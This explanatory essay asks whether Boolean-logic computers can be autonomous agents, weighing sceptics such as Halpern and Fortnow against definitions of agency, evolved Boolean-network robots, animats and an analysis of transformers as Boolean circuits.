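# Whether Digital Systems Built on Boolean Logic Can Be Autonomous Agents

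## The claim, and what it means by Boolean logic and autonomy

A digital computer is made of a very large number of switches, each either on or off. Engineers describe how the switches combine with Boolean logic, the algebra of true and false that the mathematician George Boole developed in the nineteenth century. Philosophers, biologists and computer scientists disagree about whether such a machine could ever be an autonomous agent, meaning roughly something that acts on its own account rather than merely carrying out what people have arranged for it to do. Sceptics hold that it could not, however fast or elaborate it became. The dispute predates electronics. In 1843 Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical general-purpose computer, had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do whatever people knew how to order it to perform.

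### The claim as its defenders put it

In *No Ghost in the Machine* (The American Scholar, 2020), Mark Halpern takes Lovelace's remark to mean that a computer can do only what we know how to instruct it to do, but also that it can do all of that, which is why computers keep producing feats that look like thought. A programmer may write in something close to English, but other software has to translate each line into the machine's built-in language, which consists only of elementary operations on groups of bits, the 1s and 0s of computer code. Halpern compares the computer to someone who can read Dante only in translation and so does not understand Italian. The computer works so fast that we don't notice how simple its operations are, much as a projector makes still photographs appear to move.

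Halpern addresses autonomy when he discusses military robots. He argues that whether a computer kills a man or dispenses a candy bar, its program caused it to do so, and that if anyone is responsible, it is the programmer or the commander who sent the robot out. He thinks observers are wrong to suppose that a system is deciding when its designer has put so many layers of processing between detecting a situation and acting on it that nobody, including the designer, can foresee the result. In his view, a sequence of programmed steps does not become judgment by running faster than anyone can follow. He applies the same argument to neural networks. A program that has learned to recognise cats may rely on a feature nobody has identified, but he expects that once researchers identify it, people will see the program as "just more software".

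The computer scientist Lance Fortnow put the claim more briefly in *Computers Don't Want* (2025), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. He was answering *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reason about advanced AI as though it had desires and predict that those desires would be incompatible with human needs. Fortnow thinks of computing as a Turing machine, a device that follows simple instructions and "does not have wants or desires". If an AI system seems to pursue goals, he attributes that to its training. He denies that either this behavior or our inability to understand a complicated algorithm is evidence of independent agency.

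Both men concede more than their titles suggest. Fortnow allows that AI may exhibit goal-oriented behaviour. Halpern describes antimissile defences so complex that no user could correct them during battle, so they must run as their designers built them. Such a system does a job in a changing situation with nobody directing its steps. Halpern denies, however, that the decision is the machine's. He calls it self-evident that computers cannot make independent decisions, and so never explains what an independent decision would be. Some of the letters in The American Scholar's *Responses to Our Spring 2020 Issue* objected to this kind of omission. One reader had hoped for an account of the features of human thought that robots lack, but never found one. Another saw a huge gulf between "can't think now" and "can't think in principle", an objection that applies equally to the claim about autonomy.

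Robert Wilson, the magazine's former editor, expressed the intuition behind the claim in *Autonomies*, his note introducing the article. He asked how the "dutiful 0s and 1s" could at some point "unbind themselves", and whether anyone could describe the actual instant. His question assumes that a computer could become autonomous only if its bits stopped following their rules. A commenter under Fortnow's post suggested that low-level instruction-following might be modelled as agency at a higher level of description. In that case, a computer could be autonomous while every bit kept following its rules, and there would be no such instant to describe. Choosing between these views requires some idea of what people build out of bits.

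### From bits to programs

A bit is a quantity with two possible values, written 0 and 1. Inside a chip the values are ranges of voltage, and people decide what they mean. In a heating controller, a 1 on a certain wire might mean "the room is below 19 degrees". A logic gate turns one or more bits into one bit by a fixed rule. An AND gate gives 1 only when both of its inputs are 1, so if the inputs stand for "cold" and "someone is home", the output can switch on the boiler. An OR gate gives 1 when at least one input is 1. A NOT gate swaps 0 and 1.

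Gates wired together without loops make a Boolean circuit, whose outputs depend only on the present inputs. For example:

boiler = (cold AND home) OR frost

This circuit heats an occupied room when the room is cold, and heats an empty house when the pipes might freeze. A state machine is a circuit with memory, whose next state and output depend on its present state as well as its input. Many thermostats are state machines. For example, a thermostat might turn the boiler on below 19 degrees, turn it off above 21, and leave it unchanged in between. At 20 degrees the boiler may be on or off, depending on which limit the room crossed last, and one stored bit is enough to record which limit that was.

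The Turing machine is an idealised computer that the mathematician Alan Turing described in 1936. It has a finite table of rules and an unlimited tape divided into cells. At each step it reads the symbol in one cell and, depending on that symbol and its current state, writes a symbol, moves one cell along and enters a new state. To add one to a number written as a row of strokes, the table needs only two rules. If the cell holds a stroke, the machine moves right. If the cell is blank, it writes a stroke and stops. Real computers have limited memory, so strictly speaking they are enormous state machines, but the Turing machine is the standard model of what a program can do.

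Some programs are symbolic systems, which apply explicit rules to symbols a person can read. A payroll program, for example, might have the rule "if the hours exceed 40, pay the excess at one and a half times the rate". Others are neural networks, which compute with many adjustable numbers, called weights, that are set by training rather than written by hand. A toy network with one unit could run the boiler by multiplying "cold" by 0.8 and "home" by 0.6, adding the results, and switching the boiler on if the total exceeds 1. When both inputs are 1, the total is 1.4 and the boiler runs, but when only one is 1, the total is 0.8 or 0.6 and the boiler stays off. The unit behaves like an AND gate, although the AND rule is not written anywhere in it.

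### Boolean hardware, symbolic programs

"Boolean" describes how the hardware works, and "symbolic" describes how a program is organised. The payroll rule and the neural network can run on the same chip, where gates carry out the network's multiplications on weights stored as bits. A clerk with a pencil can also follow the payroll rule without any gates. Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, whose book *Rebooting AI* the London Review of Books discussed in *Insanely Complicated, Hopelessly Inadequate*, argue that machine learning will fall short of general intelligence because such intelligence requires symbolic logic. They must mean the organisation of the program, because every neural network on a digital chip already runs on Boolean hardware.

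People who defend the claim often move from a program's rules to the hardware's rules without distinguishing them. An article on HeroX, a prize-competition website rather than a scholarly source, does this within a few lines. It starts with a satnav, which needs a rule such as "take the quickest route" before it can choose, and concludes that computers "run on pure logic", whether they consist of twelve transistors or a modern processor with neural network software. But the satnav's rule is part of its program, and somebody chose it and could have chosen another. Transistors follow the same rules under every program, and those rules have nothing to do with routes. The fact that a neural network's hardware obeys fixed rules therefore does not imply that anybody wrote down the rule by which the network sorts pictures.

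Halpern's argument rests on the premise that everything a computer does is the execution of an algorithm, a finite series of simple steps that a person could in principle carry out. It hardly depends on bits, and Lovelace was writing about a machine of decimal gear wheels. So the sceptics object to rule-following mechanism in general, and Boolean logic is the form that mechanism happens to take in present-day computers.

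### Two senses of autonomy

The word "autonomous" is at least as ambiguous. Behavioural autonomy is pursuing a goal over time in a changing environment without step-by-step human direction. Self-determined agency is acting for goals that are the system's own and not merely assigned from outside. A robot vacuum cleaner that cleans a flat for an hour, avoids the furniture and returns to its charger has a fair degree of behavioural autonomy. Whether a clean floor is in any sense the robot's own goal, or only its owner's, is a question about self-determined agency, which further observation of its cleaning will not answer.

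Philosophers who write about people usually mean the more demanding idea. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes individual autonomy as the capacity to live by reasons and motives that one takes as one's own and that are not the product of outside manipulation or distortion. Researchers in artificial life, who build lifelike systems in software and robots, are also divided. Froese, Virgo and Izquierdo, in their review of that field, *Autonomy* (2007), distinguished behavioural autonomy from constitutive autonomy, which concerns how a system is constituted. They observed that researchers who use the behavioural notion tend to play down the differences between artificial and biological agents, while those who use the constitutive notion treat those differences as absolute. Much of the apparent disagreement about machines comes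 from these different meanings of autonomy.

Even "its own goals" can be read in more than one way. *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (2024) ranks being authentic or self-governing above being merely self-regulating. It places single-celled organisms on the lower level because their reactions to light seem to depend entirely on the dispositions of their kind rather than on what each has learned. Another school, discussed later, treats a bacterium as the textbook case of an agent with its own norms.

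### A thermostat or a bacterium

In *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, Franklin and Graesser (1996) wanted a definition that would cover people, animals, robots and software but still distinguish agents from ordinary programs. By their definition, an autonomous agent is part of an environment, senses and acts on that environment, does so over time in pursuit of its own agenda, and affects what it senses later through its actions. A payroll program fails because its output does not normally affect its later input and because it runs once, then waits to be called again. A spell checker run on a finished document typically fails too, although one that corrects text as the writer types might pass. Franklin and Graesser acknowledge that a thermostat passes and that the class of agents is probably too large to be useful without further requirements, such as learning.

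The meaning of Franklin and Graesser's definition depends on the phrase "its own agenda". They count an agenda as a system's own if the system acts on it, and they expressly include goals "designed in by some other agent". Their definition therefore covers something close to a minimal form of behavioural autonomy, but not self-determined agency.

In *Defining Agency* (2009), Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde object that definitions of this sort use words like "action" and "goal" without explaining them. Their own definition requires an agent to be an individual in its own right (individuality), to be the active source of its interactions with the environment (interactional asymmetry), and to regulate those interactions by its own norms (normativity).

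Their argument for individuality is a regress. An observer can draw a line around almost anything, such as the desk, lamp and papers that make up a "workplace". If a system counts as one thing only because an observer says so, the observer's own unity needs explaining, and adding a second observer only postpones the problem. Some systems must therefore separate themselves from their surroundings, as living cells do by continually rebuilding themselves and their membranes. On this view, a robot is called an agent only loosely, because its parts are held together mechanically and its designer judges the whole by standards the designer finds useful.

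Asymmetry proves harder to pin down. Spending energy cannot be the test, since a gliding bird acts while the wind does most of the work. Statistical influence fails as well, because a person diving off a cliff and a person falling off it look nearly the same to any such measure once they are in the air. Barandiaran and colleagues settle on modulation. Write S for the state of the agent, E for the state of the environment and Q for the conditions under which the two affect each other:

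dS/dt = F(S, E; Q)

dE/dt = G(S, E; Q)

Δp = H(S), during some interval T, where p is part of Q

The agent and the environment change each other symmetrically in the upper two equations, but the last equation is asymmetrical. At certain times the agent's own state alters some of the conditions of the exchange, as when the diver's leg muscles turn standing on rock into free fall. The environment does not typically alter those conditions.

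Normativity separates action from mere movement. A planet cannot fail to follow its orbit, whereas an agent can fail at what it is doing, and the standard by which it fails has to come from the agent. In the simplest living things it comes from the need to stay alive. The authors try their conditions on five cases:

| Case | An individual in its own right? | Active source of the interaction? | Norm from within? | Agent? |
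|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No, the container bounds it | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No, the flow is unregulated | Yes, if the flow benefits the cell | No |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No, the mother drives it | Yes | No |
| Bacterium steering by its metabolic needs | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

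A thermostat meets few of these criteria. It arguably modulates something, since it changes how heat enters the room. But a factory assembled it, its owner sets the dial, and if the room freezes, the heating has failed by the owner's standard without leaving the thermostat worse off.

### What "cannot in principle" rules out

The meaning of the sceptical claim depends on how "autonomous agent" is defined. Under Franklin and Graesser's definition, the claim is false. The definition places no condition on the mechanism, so a thermostat that runs on a few logic gates and a stored bit is a counterexample. A sceptic may fairly reply that agency this easy to attain is not worth having, but that is an objection to the definition rather than to Boolean logic.

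Under the three conditions of Barandiaran and colleagues, the claim means that no digital system could sustain itself and steer by what sustaining itself requires. This is far more plausible, but it still does not follow from the definition, which mentions neither logic nor computers. Barandiaran and colleagues hold that life is sufficient for agency but not necessary, and they leave room for other self-sustaining networks, such as sensorimotor loops and social habits. Even if no current digital system meets the conditions, a further premise is needed to show that none could. *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?* (Soto and Sonnenschein, 2025) offers the premise that software is independent of the hardware it runs on, whereas an organism's functions are inseparable from the particular materials that compose it. Yet it concludes only that machine agency is "unlikely". *Transforming Agency*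 (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) found that large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, fail the conditions of individuality and normativity and partly fail asymmetry, but this finding covers one type of system and does not prove that every possible digital system would fail.

Defenders of the claim give six main reasons, and a person can accept some and reject others. The objection about simple gates most directly challenges behavioural autonomy. The other five mainly concern whether the system's goals and actions are its own.

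1. Gates are too limited. Each performs one trivial operation, and piling up trivial operations never yields the pursuit of a goal. Some people accept this for ordinary programs and exempt neural networks, an exemption that Halpern refuses.
2. Computers are deterministic, so that one can always trace the causes of what they do to something outside them, as an essay on the website Counterbalance argues about machines in general.
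3. Something outside has to set them going. A computer, in Halpern's words, "never initiates any new action".
4. Their goals come from programmers, users or training. This is the core of Fortnow's case.
5. Their symbols mean nothing to them. One correspondent of The American Scholar maintained that a computer cannot even add, since it only shifts voltages and charges that people then read as sums.
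6. They have no body to keep alive. An artificial agent, Soto and Sonnenschein argue, could not maintain or reproduce itself or make its own hardware, as an organism makes its own substance.

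## How logic gates can produce goal-directed behaviour

No single logic gate pursues a goal. People who think gates are too limited for autonomy infer that a large collection of gates cannot pursue one either, however the gates are connected. We can test that inference by examining a circuit small enough to follow gate by gate.

### From a truth table to a circuit

Suppose a small robot has two light sensors at the front, L on the left and R on the right. Each gives 1 when light falls on it, and both give 1 when a lamp is straight ahead. The robot also stores one bit, M, which records which sensor was last lit alone (1 for right, 0 for left). At each step it turns right, turns left or goes forward. A designer who wants it to find a lamp can start by listing what it should do in every situation, without needing a formula. Three bits have eight possible combinations, so the list, which engineers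 call a truth table, has eight rows.

| L | R | M | Turn right | Turn left | Forward | Next M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A mechanical recipe turns any column into a circuit. For each row that has a 1 in the column, write an AND expression that is true in that row and nowhere else, then join the expressions with OR. "Turn right" has a 1 in three rows:

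turn right = (NOT L AND NOT R AND M) OR (NOT L AND R AND NOT M) OR (NOT L AND R AND M)

The last two expressions differ only in M, so M makes no difference there and they shrink to one. The same procedure gives the other two actions:

turn right = (R AND NOT L) OR (NOT L AND NOT R AND M)

turn left = (L AND NOT R) OR (NOT L AND NOT R AND NOT M)

forward = L AND R

This recipe works for every truth table. A column with no 1s needs only a contradiction such as L AND NOT L, and more inputs only add rows. AND, OR and NOT therefore suffice for every rule that assigns a definite output to each of a finite number of input patterns. Logicians call such a set of gates functionally complete. AND and OR alone are not complete, because in a circuit made only of those two, changing an input from 0 to 1 can never change the output from 1 to 0. NAND, which gives 0 only when both its inputs are 1, is enough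 by itself. Feeding one signal to both inputs makes a NOT gate, a NOT after a NAND makes an AND, and a NOT on each input of a NAND makes an OR.

### Why most functions need enormous circuits

A truth table with n inputs has 2^n rows, and the output in each row can be 0 or 1, so there are 2^(2^n) different functions. Two inputs allow 16 functions, three allow 256 and five allow more than four billion. Functional completeness means that a circuit exists for each function, but it doesn't limit the circuit's size. In 1949 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, used a counting argument to show that most functions need impractically large circuits when n is large, without examining any particular function.

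Suppose a circuit has s gates with two inputs each. Every gate computes one of the 16 two-input functions, and each of its inputs comes either from one of the n outside signals or from one of the s gates. That leaves at most 16(n + s)² choices per gate. Any of the s gates may supply the final output, so:

number of circuits ≤ s × [16(n + s)²]^s

If there are fewer circuits of a given size than functions, some functions have no circuit of that size. For 20 inputs, there are 2^1,048,576 functions but fewer than 2^1,013,000 circuits with 30,000 gates, so fewer than one function in 2^35,000 can have a circuit that small. For 64 inputs, nearly all functions need more than 10^17 gates, far more than any chip contains.

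The functions people care about tend to be exceptions, because they have regularities that a circuit can exploit. One example is the rule "give 1 if an odd number of the inputs are 1". For 20 inputs, the row-by-row recipe produces 524,288 AND expressions, none of which can be merged, but a chain of 19 XOR gates computes the same function (XOR, or "exclusive or", gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1). A sceptic can therefore accept functional completeness and still doubt that a particular competence fits into a circuit anyone could build. To settle that doubt, someone has to find such a circuit.

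### Feedback as memory

Without M, the robot would have a more basic problem than size. When neither sensor detects light, a circuit without loops receives the same input whether the lamp has just vanished to the left or to the right, so it must respond in the same way to both. The remedy is to feed an output back as an input one step later. The last column of the truth table gives the rule for the next value of M, written M':

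M' = (R AND NOT L) OR (M AND NOT (L XOR R))

The first part makes the bit 1 when light falls only on the right sensor. The second part keeps the old value whenever the two sensors agree. When light falls only on the left sensor, both parts are 0, so the bit is 0. If the formulas share their intermediate results, the whole controller needs at most fourteen AND, OR and NOT gates, plus the stored bit.

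This kind of memory does not require electronics. *No-brainer* (2024) describes soft robots evolved to move one way or the other depending on two stimuli, with movement in one direction counted as a 1. Its swarm combines one robot that acts as an AND gate with four that act as NAND gates, arranged so that some respond to the movements of others. One robot in this swarm follows the first outside signal only while the second is present. When the second signal stops, the robot keeps moving in the direction the first signal last indicated.

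### Six steps in search of a lamp

Now let somebody carry the lamp around while the robot runs, starting with M at 0.

| Step | Position of the lamp | L | R | M | Action | Next M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Straight ahead | 1 | 1 | 0 | Forward | 0 |
| 2 | Off to the right | 0 | 1 | 0 | Turn right | 1 |
| 3 | Behind and to the right, out of view | 0 | 0 | 1 | Turn right | 1 |
| 4 | Still out of view | 0 | 0 | 1 | Turn right | 1 |
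| 5 | Back in view of the right sensor | 0 | 1 | 1 | Turn right | 1 |
| 6 | Straight ahead | 1 | 1 | 1 | Forward | 1 |

At steps 3 and 4 no light reaches the robot, but it keeps turning towards the side where the lamp disappeared. Had the lamp left on the other side, M would have been 0 and the robot would have turned left with the same sensor readings. Nobody steers the robot or wrote down its path in advance, because the path depends on where the lamp goes. The robot therefore has a very modest degree of behavioural autonomy. If someone switches the lamp off, it will turn on the spot until its battery runs out.

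The stored bit does something that no sensor reading could do at that moment. Marstaller, Hintze and Adami (2012), in *The evolution of representation in simple cognitive networks*, proposed a measure for this. They define representation as the information that a system's internal states carry about its surroundings beyond what its sensors already carry:

representation = I(surroundings : internal states | sensors)

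Suppose the robot is in the dark and the lamp is equally likely to be on either side. If M is always right about the side, it carries one bit of information about the lamp. If M is wrong one time in ten, perhaps because the lamp went round behind the robot, it carries about 0.53 bits. Marstaller and colleagues evolved simulated agents to perform a task and found that this quantity rose as the agents adapted.

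A sceptic can still object that the goal of seeking the lamp came from the designer, who wrote the truth table. This objection is weaker for controllers whose rules nobody wrote.

### Controllers found by trial and error

A Boolean network consists of nodes that each hold a 0 or a 1. At every step, a fixed truth table determines each node's new value from the values of a few other nodes. The biologist Stuart Kauffman introduced such networks as a model of genes switching one another on and off. Since the nodes can form loops, a Boolean network is a state machine built from gates.

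In *Boolean network robotics*, Roli, Manfroni and colleagues (2011) used a Boolean network to control a robot in a square arena one metre across, with a light in a corner. The robot had to approach the light until it detected a sharp sound like a hand clap, and from then on move away from the light. The sound lasted only a moment, so the robot needed to store the fact that it had happened. The network had 20 nodes with three inputs each. One node received the sound signal, four encoded the direction of the light and two drove the wheels.

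The researchers started from random connections and random truth tables. They left the connections alone and repeatedly flipped a randomly chosen table entry, keeping the change if the robot performed no worse in simulation. Its error was a weighted average of the share of steps on which it failed to approach the light before the clap and the share on which it failed to retreat afterwards. The first 5,000 of the 25,000 attempts included no clap, so that the robot could first learn to approach the light reliably.

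Four of the 30 runs succeeded, or 13%. In the other 26, the robot approached the light correctly but never switched to avoiding it. When Roli and colleagues transferred the best network to a real e-puck, a small two-wheeled robot, it worked from various starting positions and with various clap times, and corrected its course after being moved. The low success rate reflects the crude search method, which can get stuck on a partial solution. It does not weaken the case against the sceptic's inference, because one working network would be enough to make that case.

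In the experiment of Braccini, Roli and Kauffman (2020), in *Online adaptation in robots as biological development provides phenotypic plasticity*, the gates did not change at all. Each simulated robot received a random network of 100 or 1,000 nodes and had to circle a central box without hitting it or the walls. The robot could change only which nodes its 24 proximity sensors fed into. Every two minutes it rewired between one and six sensors at random, and kept the new wiring if its score improved. The score for each step was:

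F = (1 − p) × (1 − |v_left − v_right|) × (v_left + v_right) / 2

Here p is the strongest reading from any proximity sensor, and each v is 1 if that wheel is running and 0 if not. Driving straight in open space scores 1, while standing still or turning scores 0. Because the robot has to turn sometimes, the researchers considered an average above 0.7 good. After four simulated hours, a large fraction of the networks had reached that level, although nobody had chosen any of their gates to avoid obstacles.

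The kind of random network strongly affected how well it adapted. When a single node is flipped, the disturbance tends to die out in an "ordered" network and spread in a "chaotic" one. "Critical" networks, which lie on the border between these two regimes, adapted best. With three inputs per node, a network is critical when about 21% or 79% of the entries in its truth tables are 1s. In this task only the 21% setting did well, because a 1 from a sensor meant an obstacle. When the researchers made a 0 mean an obstacle, the 79% setting did well instead.

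Braccini, Roli and colleagues (2022), in *On the Criticality of Adaptive Boolean Network Robots*, used a harder task. Their simulated robots had to pick up an object in a blue zone and deposit it in a green one, with no sensor to indicate whether they were carrying anything. Over 500 periods of 80 seconds, each robot adapted by changing its network's connections to sensors and motors, the network itself, or both. Critical networks again had the best average scores, usually without any change to their gates, and chaotic ones almost never did well. The paper compares scores across types of network but gives no success rate, and it gives the number of nodes as 1,000 in one place and 100 in another. Still, the results extend the earlier finding to a task that a robot cannot do well by reacting only to its current sensor readings.

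### Evolved animats

A second line of research evolves whole circuits, including the connections. *Markov Brains* (Hintze, Edlund and colleagues, 2017) describes the method. A Markov Brain consists of nodes, and gates that read some nodes and write to others. In the basic version, the nodes hold 0s and 1s. At each step, the program copies the sensor readings into the input nodes, runs all the gates at once, and uses the output nodes to move a simulated animal, or animat. A long string of numbers, the genome, specifies the gates. Certain pairs of numbers mark the start of a gate, and the numbers after them determine its truth table and which nodes it reads and writes. Mutations can therefore add, remove, rewire or alter gates. Animats that perform well leave more copies of their genomes in the next generation. Engineers have since trained networks of gates by gradient descent instead, the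 usual method for neural networks.

Edlund, Chaumont and colleagues (2011), in *Integrated information increases with fitness in the evolution of animats*, evolved animats to cross a maze of parallel walls, each with one door. A signal in each doorway showed whether the next door was to the right, but it disappeared as soon as the animat left the doorway. Each brain had twelve nodes: six for sensors, two for movement and four for internal use. The researchers ran 64 separate evolutions, each with a population of 300 genomes over 50,000 generations, and tested the evolved animats on ten new random mazes.

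The best animat reached 88% of the maximum score, while an optimal hand-written controller reached 93%. Runs scored either above 70% or below about 60%. An animat could exceed 70% only by using the signal in the doorway, which requires at least one bit of memory. In the best run, this memory appeared around generation 15,000.

Edlund and colleagues explained exactly how the best animat worked. Its genome coded for 17 gates, of which nine mattered, and four of those were plain NOT gates. One internal node stored the direction of the next door by writing its own value back to itself until the animat reached the wall, much as M stores the side of the lamp. An animat from a different run, which scored 74%, used another method. Its memory node defaulted to "left", switched to "right" only when the doorway signal required it, and returned to the default once the animat was moving right.

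Halpern's phrase "just more software" fits this animat, since the researchers traced its behaviour to individual nodes. But the animat still gets through new mazes, so its goal-directed behaviour was not an illusion caused by ignorance of the circuit. Halpern could accept this and still deny that the animat decides anything.

The researchers built a little randomness into each of these gates, so they were not strictly Boolean. Other experiments removed it. The networks in *Can Transfer Entropy Infer Information Flow in Neuronal Circuits for Cognitive Processing?* (2019) consist entirely of deterministic gates with two inputs and one output, and a node stores its state by repeatedly writing to itself. *Evolution leads to a diversity of motion-detection neuronal circuits* (2018) likewise restricts each gate to the 16 possible two-input truth tables. For *Evolution of Integrated Causal Structures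 in Animats*, researchers bred populations of 100 animats with deterministic gates for 60,000 generations. Others have since used this type of experiment to test measures of autonomy.

Marstaller and colleagues also used deterministic gates, for a task that demands some anticipation. Blocks fall diagonally through a grid 20 squares high, and the animat at the bottom must catch the small ones and avoid the large. It has four upward-facing sensors with a blind spot in the middle. Only three of the eight possible sensor patterns identify the block's size, so the animat has to combine readings from several moments and move to where the block will land. *Information Fragmentation, Encryption and Information Flow in Complex Biological Networks* examines three Markov Brains that evolved to a perfect score on a task of this kind. These examples show that such networks can master the task, but not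 how often evolution produces one that does.

### Fixed senses and assigned scores

Logic gates with feedback can therefore pursue a goal, even when nobody has written the rules, so the simplicity of gates doesn't mean that circuits built from them are aimless. But every task so far had a fixed list of sensors, a fixed list of actions and a single score. Success at such tasks is weak evidence of open-ended competence, the ability to cope with situations and possibilities that nobody listed beforehand.

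Braccini, Roli and Kauffman describe this limitation more precisely using a distinction from Peter Cariani, a theorist of adaptive devices. Cariani distinguished devices that can improve the computation connecting their sensors to their actions from devices that can build new sensors and effectors, and so change what they can respond to. He considered the second ability necessary for what he called epistemic autonomy, in which a system forms its own points of view on the world. In the 1950s the cyberneticist Gordon Pask built a device that had this ability to some degree. It consisted of electrodes in a solution of ferrous sulphate, and it became sensitive to sound or to magnetic fields. Braccini and colleagues acknowledge that their robot, by comparison, chooses from a limited set of possibilities. Andrea Roli, who worked on all the Boolean network robots described here, later argued that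 algorithmic systems in general cannot discover new uses for things as organisms do.

These examples also raise the question of whose goal the robot pursues. Nothing in the lamp-seeker's fourteen gates refers to seeking. If a mechanic swapped the wires that control left and right turns, the same gates would turn the robot away from any lamp to its left or right. Although nobody designed the circuits in the experiments by hand, the researchers decided that approaching a light or catching a small block would count as success, and they discarded the circuits that did something else.

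In *Sensory–Motor Loop Adaptation in Boolean Network Robots*, Braccini, Gardinazzi and colleagues (2024) tried to avoid assigning a task. They simulated networks of 100 nodes and designated three nodes in each as essential. They recorded the average activity of those three while the network ran alone, and treated it as the network's healthy condition. They then connected the network to unfamiliar environments, which were also Boolean networks and often disturbed the essential nodes. The network could change which of its nodes acted on the environment and which features of the environment they affected. It kept a change only if the essential nodes ended up no further from their healthy averages.

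Of 500 critical networks, 266 moved closer to their healthy condition after a disturbance, 173 were disturbed and did not recover at all, and 61 were not disturbed by their environments. The networks that improved recovered 38% of the lost distance on average, and some recovered all of it. Some networks used the environment's own dynamics, for instance by holding their output constant to produce an oscillating signal at their sensors.

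The network's target comes from its own earlier activity, so it is closer to a bacterium that steers by its metabolic needs than to a robot that seeks a lamp. But the experimenters chose the essential nodes and decided that a departure from the average was bad for the network, which would have kept updating as before even if it had never recovered its average.

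## Whether neural networks are an exception

Many people who think an ordinary program can never act on its own make an exception for neural networks. A network computes with graded numbers, not just true and false. It spreads what it has learned over many weights, so no single weight stands for a word or a fact. It follows no rules that anyone can read. If these differences exempt networks, the claim about Boolean logic applies to payroll programs and satnavs but not to most present-day AI.

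Halpern denies that neural networks are an exception, and the question matters to his opponents too. If a network on a digital chip amounts to a circuit with memory, then any argument that gates could never make up an agent also applies to the network, and anything the network does is something gates can do. So nobody can consistently hold that gates could never make up an agent but that a network running on them could be one.

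### Neurons that work as gates

The first mathematical model of a neural network was a model of logic. In *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity* (1943), the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts treated a nerve cell as a unit that either fires or does not. In the form that textbooks now use, the unit fires, like the one-unit network that ran the boiler, if the weighted sum of its inputs reaches a threshold θ:

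output = 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ ≥ θ, otherwise 0

A threshold unit with two inputs, each with a weight of 1, is an AND gate if its threshold is 2 and an OR gate if its threshold is 1. A unit with one input, a weight of −1 and a threshold of 0 is a NOT gate. These three gates are enough to build a circuit for any truth table.

No single unit can compute XOR. It must not fire when both inputs are 0, so θ must be greater than 0. It must fire when only one input is 1, so w₁ and w₂ must each be at least θ. Their sum is then at least 2θ, which is more than θ, so the unit also fires when both inputs are 1, when it should not. Three units together can compute XOR. One computes OR, another computes AND, and the third subtracts the AND result from the OR result and fires if the difference is at least 1.

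| x₁ | x₂ | OR unit | AND unit | OR − AND | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Besides being able to act as gates, neurons can also be built from gates, which can add and multiply numbers. An XOR gate produces the units digit of the sum of two one-bit numbers, and an AND gate produces the carry. A single AND gate multiplies them. Longer numbers need more of the same gates. This works for the graded numbers in a digital network because the chip stores each one in a fixed number of bits. Eight bits allow 256 different values and sixteen allow 65,536, so the numbers still change in steps, though the steps are small.

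### A language model as a Boolean function

The same holds for the largest networks. A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each token that might come next. *Position* (Cui, Wei and He, 2026) describes a deployed model as one fixed function that takes a window of at most N tokens and computes these probabilities at a fixed numerical precision. If the vocabulary has 128,000 tokens, 17 bits are enough to identify each one, and a window of 256,000 tokens holds about 4.35 million bits. One run of the model is therefore a Boolean function with that many inputs.

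Every Boolean function has a circuit, so the important fact about a trained network's circuit is its unusually small size. Multiplying two eight-bit numbers takes roughly 300 gates, so a model with a billion weights needs around 300 billion gates to do the multiplications for one token. A typical Boolean function with 4.35 million inputs would need more than 2^4,000,000 gates. Real chips use even fewer gates than the network's full circuit by reusing the same multipliers and storing the intermediate results, which makes the chip a state machine.

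Boolean circuits can describe chatbots even though chatbots usually give different answers to the same question. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, a survey of the field, distinguish the network, which computes the probabilities deterministically, from the sampling procedure, which then draws a token. If the next token should be "yes" three times out of four and "no" otherwise, the procedure can take two random bits and choose "no" only when both are 1, which is a NAND gate with random inputs. Theorists therefore treat a randomised network as an ordinary circuit C(x, r), where x is the text and r is a string of random bits.

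### What one pass through a transformer can compute

A more precise comparison depends on the architecture. Nearly all large language models are transformers, networks that process all the tokens of a text in parallel through a fixed number of layers. Each layer first mixes information between positions, in an operation called attention. The result at position i is a weighted average of vectors v computed at the positions it may consult:

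yᵢ = αᵢ₁v₁ + αᵢ₂v₂ + … + αᵢₙvₙ

The weights α add up to 1 and are larger for positions whose content is more relevant to position i. A small network then transforms the result at each position separately. In models that generate text, each position can use information only from itself and earlier positions.

A longer text makes this computation wider, but the number of layers stays the same. Complexity theorists model such shallow computations as circuits of constant depth, where depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. A problem belongs to the class AC0 if constant-depth circuits can solve it using AND, OR and NOT gates that accept any number of inputs, and if the number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length. The class TC0 also allows majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1. This makes TC0 strictly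 larger than AC0, because no AC0 circuits can compute the majority of n bits.

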